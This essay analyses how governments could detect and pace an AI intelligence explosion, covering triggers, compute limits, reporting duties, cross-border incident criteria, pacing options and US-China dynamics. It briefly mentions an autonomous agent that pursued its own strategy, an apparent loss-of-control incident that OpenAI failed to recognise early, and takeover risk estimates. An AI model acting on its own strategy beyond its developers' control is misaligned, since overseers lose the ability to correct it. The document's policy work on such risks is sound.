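If legislators wait until after an event to write a law, the danger grows while they agree on what happened, define what they want to regulate, choose a remedy and decide who can appeal. With a trigger agreed in advance, officials only have to confirm that it has been met and start the response. If that took a month and progress had sped up tenfold, ten months' worth of progress would happen in the meantime, compared with ten years' worth for a law that took as long as SB 53.

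It is hard to choose a trigger that will still make sense when it is needed. Training compute is a popular choice because inspectors can measure it. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes MIRI's proposal for an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations. But better software lets developers do more with the same compute. If software improves threefold a year, a training run just under the limit will be three times as effective a year from now. If software progress were ten times faster, it would be 3^10, or about 59,000, times as effective. A fixed limit on compute could therefore become nearly useless within months of the start of an intelligence explosion, unless the agreement itself prevented most of that software progress.

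MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people could agree now to treat an intelligence explosion as having begun once AI has automated, say, 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers. This trigger would help if change were gradual and no single step seemed large enough to justify a response. But the wording would have to be much more exact, because the result depends on how automation is measured. In 2026 AI was writing most of Anthropic's approved code, which would meet the 50% threshold, but it was completing only about a quarter of the company's research and development work with just high-level supervision.

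### Who would see the evidence?

AI companies would see nearly all of these indicators first, and often nobody else would see them. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting rules either don't properly cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what the company has to measure. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and outside auditors on:

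- the share of research contributions that AI produces, and how fast algorithms are improving,
- how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI systems,
- how a company decides to use a new model internally, and who supervises it,
- incidents that involve internal systems.

The second item would help settle whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. Outsiders currently have to estimate this from limited public data.

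Reports also go out of date. If progress were 10 times faster, two and a half years' worth would happen between quarterly reports. Auditors working inside the company could see changes as they happen. Chan and colleagues compare them to the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. The six companies have promised to hire auditors who could do some of this work, but the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

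Congress is considering at least two stronger bills, both described in a 2026 report on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models with a demonstrated ability to substantially speed up AI research. IFP also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main group of AI evaluators, so that the government has people who can understand the reports.

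A regulator could also come from the industry. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) said that companies and the administration might soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Such a body could probably hire experts and change its rules faster than a government agency, but the companies it supervised might have too much influence over it.

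### When should an incident cross borders?

An incident can also trigger a response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when one country should alert others. The criteria include whether AI helped cause the incident, how severe the harm was, whether it could spread across borders and whether anyone could reverse it. Each incident then gets one of three results: escalate (countries need to coordinate), alert (they should share information) or discard.

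Their main criticism of existing law is that most reporting duties begin only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Thieves would use stolen weights outside the developer's systems, so the developer might never learn about the harm.

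Public health has a better rule, under which countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would similarly escalate three kinds of event immediately, without waiting for harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. They would also group incidents that share a cause, since many small failures can add up to a large one.

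The researchers tried the criteria on ten cases, including cyber-espionage, deepfakes and an influence campaign. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The case of an autonomous agent that pursued its own strategy led only to an alert, even though loss of control is one of the three events that should trigger immediate escalation. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. For harms that build up slowly across millions of users, the researchers suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud.

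The attack on Hugging Face shows what such criteria could add. According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. A rule about loss of control would probably have covered it, but a rule can be applied only once someone recognises what has happened, and OpenAI missed the early signs. Better criteria would therefore have sped up other countries' responses more than OpenAI's.

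### Three priorities

Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, propose three priorities for governments. The first is to use the reports and auditors already described to find out how far companies have automated their research.

The second is to gain ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion. Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could require companies to run risky tests on computers with no outside connection. They could also use tax breaks, prizes or promises to buy the results to direct AI towards safety research and neglected diseases. Countries could share information about incidents with each other, run war games and develop ways to verify that others are keeping an agreement.

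The third priority is to prepare society for the effects, which includes helping governments respond faster and protecting checks on power. Courts, legislatures and citizens would need good AI of their own to detect and challenge an executive's unlawful uses of AI.

The list is broad, and Chan and colleagues mostly ask policymakers to "consider" each measure. This leaves open the hardest choices, including how fast is too fast and who should decide.

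### Limiting the pace by law

The AI Futures Project is much more specific. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options for American regulation. It proposes starting with the simplest and moving towards the last, choosing only one of the middle two.

| Option | How it would work | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving their best models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers | In that form, it leaves no compute for safety research |
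| Compute shares | At least 70% of compute serves customers and 25% goes to safety research that companies publish | It gains most of its time early, when AI is less dangerous |
| Older models only | Companies may use AI in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide which activities count as AI research |
| Risk limit | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the company must stay below a maximum | It depends on judgement, which companies and officials can try to influence |

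Under the second option, auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Requiring companies to publish what they do with that 25% solves this problem, because any company that used that share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

The nine-month rule, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, has more effect the faster AI is improving. People who doubt an explosion will happen could therefore accept the rule, because they would expect to lose little by it.

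The project prefers the risk limit, though its example is alarming. Lifland and colleagues suppose that going at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation could reduce it to around 40% without letting China get ahead. They say this means an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies, which does add up to about 42% over a year and a half. But slowing down would lengthen the dangerous period. If it lasted two and a half years, each company's limit would have to be nearer 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. Nobody can currently measure risks like these, so the figures are best read as an illustration of how bad the project thinks the situation is.

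Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, an auditor would check the figures, and companies could use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, compared with the few days the project expects from Anthropic's own training delay.

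The AI Futures Project doesn't think a year is enough, and wants governments to use it to negotiate a lasting agreement. Its long-term proposal is *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Under the deal, all AI research becomes public, so countries can check on each other and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to stop anyone from racing ahead with idle chips if the deal collapses. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

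Lifland and colleagues are confident that strict limits should apply by the time AI reaches Automated Coder, the project's milestone for fully automated coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives median dates for this milestone ranging from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland). A law introduced in December 2026 would take effect in December 2027 if it moved as fast as SB 53, or in October 2028 if it moved as fast as the RAISE Act. Either date would fall after Kokotajlo's median but before Lifland's. Lifland and colleagues say the government could impose some limits today with little setup, but others might need Congress.

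### Power, rivals and lost time

A government that can slow AI can also abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. The June order shows that this could happen, since the government relied on another company's claims to act against a company it was already fighting. Lifland and colleagues argue that limits on compute are less open to abuse than risk assessments because the same percentage applies to every company. But the same percentage can affect companies differently. A company with many customers could easily use 70% of its compute to serve them, while a research company with no product would have to leave most of its chips idle. Officials could also audit some companies more strictly than others.

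Foreign rivals are a harder problem. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the more important advantage is that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. As AI does more of the research, more compute means more researchers, so the United States could speed up again if it had to. This is a good argument that the United States could slow down briefly without losing the race, provided export controls keep working. But a slowdown wouldn't necessarily make the world safe, since a Chinese company could still build something dangerous while American companies waited.

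That is why Lifland now wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than any American lead over China. If China refused a deal, he would have American companies resume research, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, although he supports a legal limit on how fast AI improves AI. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, and neither has much evidence on that.

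Delay also does harm, and faster progress increases that harm. If AI would otherwise bring ten years of medical progress in a year, a one-year delay makes patients wait an extra year for it, and some will die waiting. IFP tries to reduce this harm by limiting only research activities that pass a threshold for severe risk, and by moving the compute and staff to safety, protection and wider use of existing AI. That would preserve many of the near-term benefits, though cures that require more capable AI would still come later. Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on the size of the risk. A year's delay would be easy to justify if it cut the chance of catastrophe by even a few percentage points, but not if it cut the chance by one in a million.

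### Could governments leave it to better AI?

AI might speed up governments as well as companies. It could compare drafts of a law, find loopholes, summarise thousands of public comments and test whether a reported security flaw is real. That last task would have been useful in June. But negotiation, votes and notice periods took up much of the time in the legislative timelines. Suppose a law takes 24 months, nine of them for drafting and analysis. If AI did that part instantly, the law would still take 15 months. If progress were ten times faster than normal, twelve and a half years' worth would happen in that time.

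Governments might be able to postpone some difficult decisions until superintelligent AI can advise them, but others can't wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse think waiting makes sense for some problems. There is little point in people searching for drugs that AI will soon find much faster, and rules for nanotechnology can probably wait too.

Some dangers arrive before AI is advanced enough to give good advice about them. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or a company. If it succeeded, others couldn't use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control the superintelligence.

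Some opportunities to set rules are temporary. Governments are setting the norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last important space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

An agreement can also be easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would have no reason to share. This supports the timing in *AI 2040*, where the two countries sign their deal before either has won.

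Finally, governments have to be able to use AI advice. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Changing procurement rules and training staff would take time, but both could start immediately. Officials may also ignore good advice they dislike, as they often do when it comes from people.

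Better AI won't quickly change who is in charge either. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026). The new House will serve until January 2029, well past Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder, so the people who would have to pass any American law before then have already won their seats.
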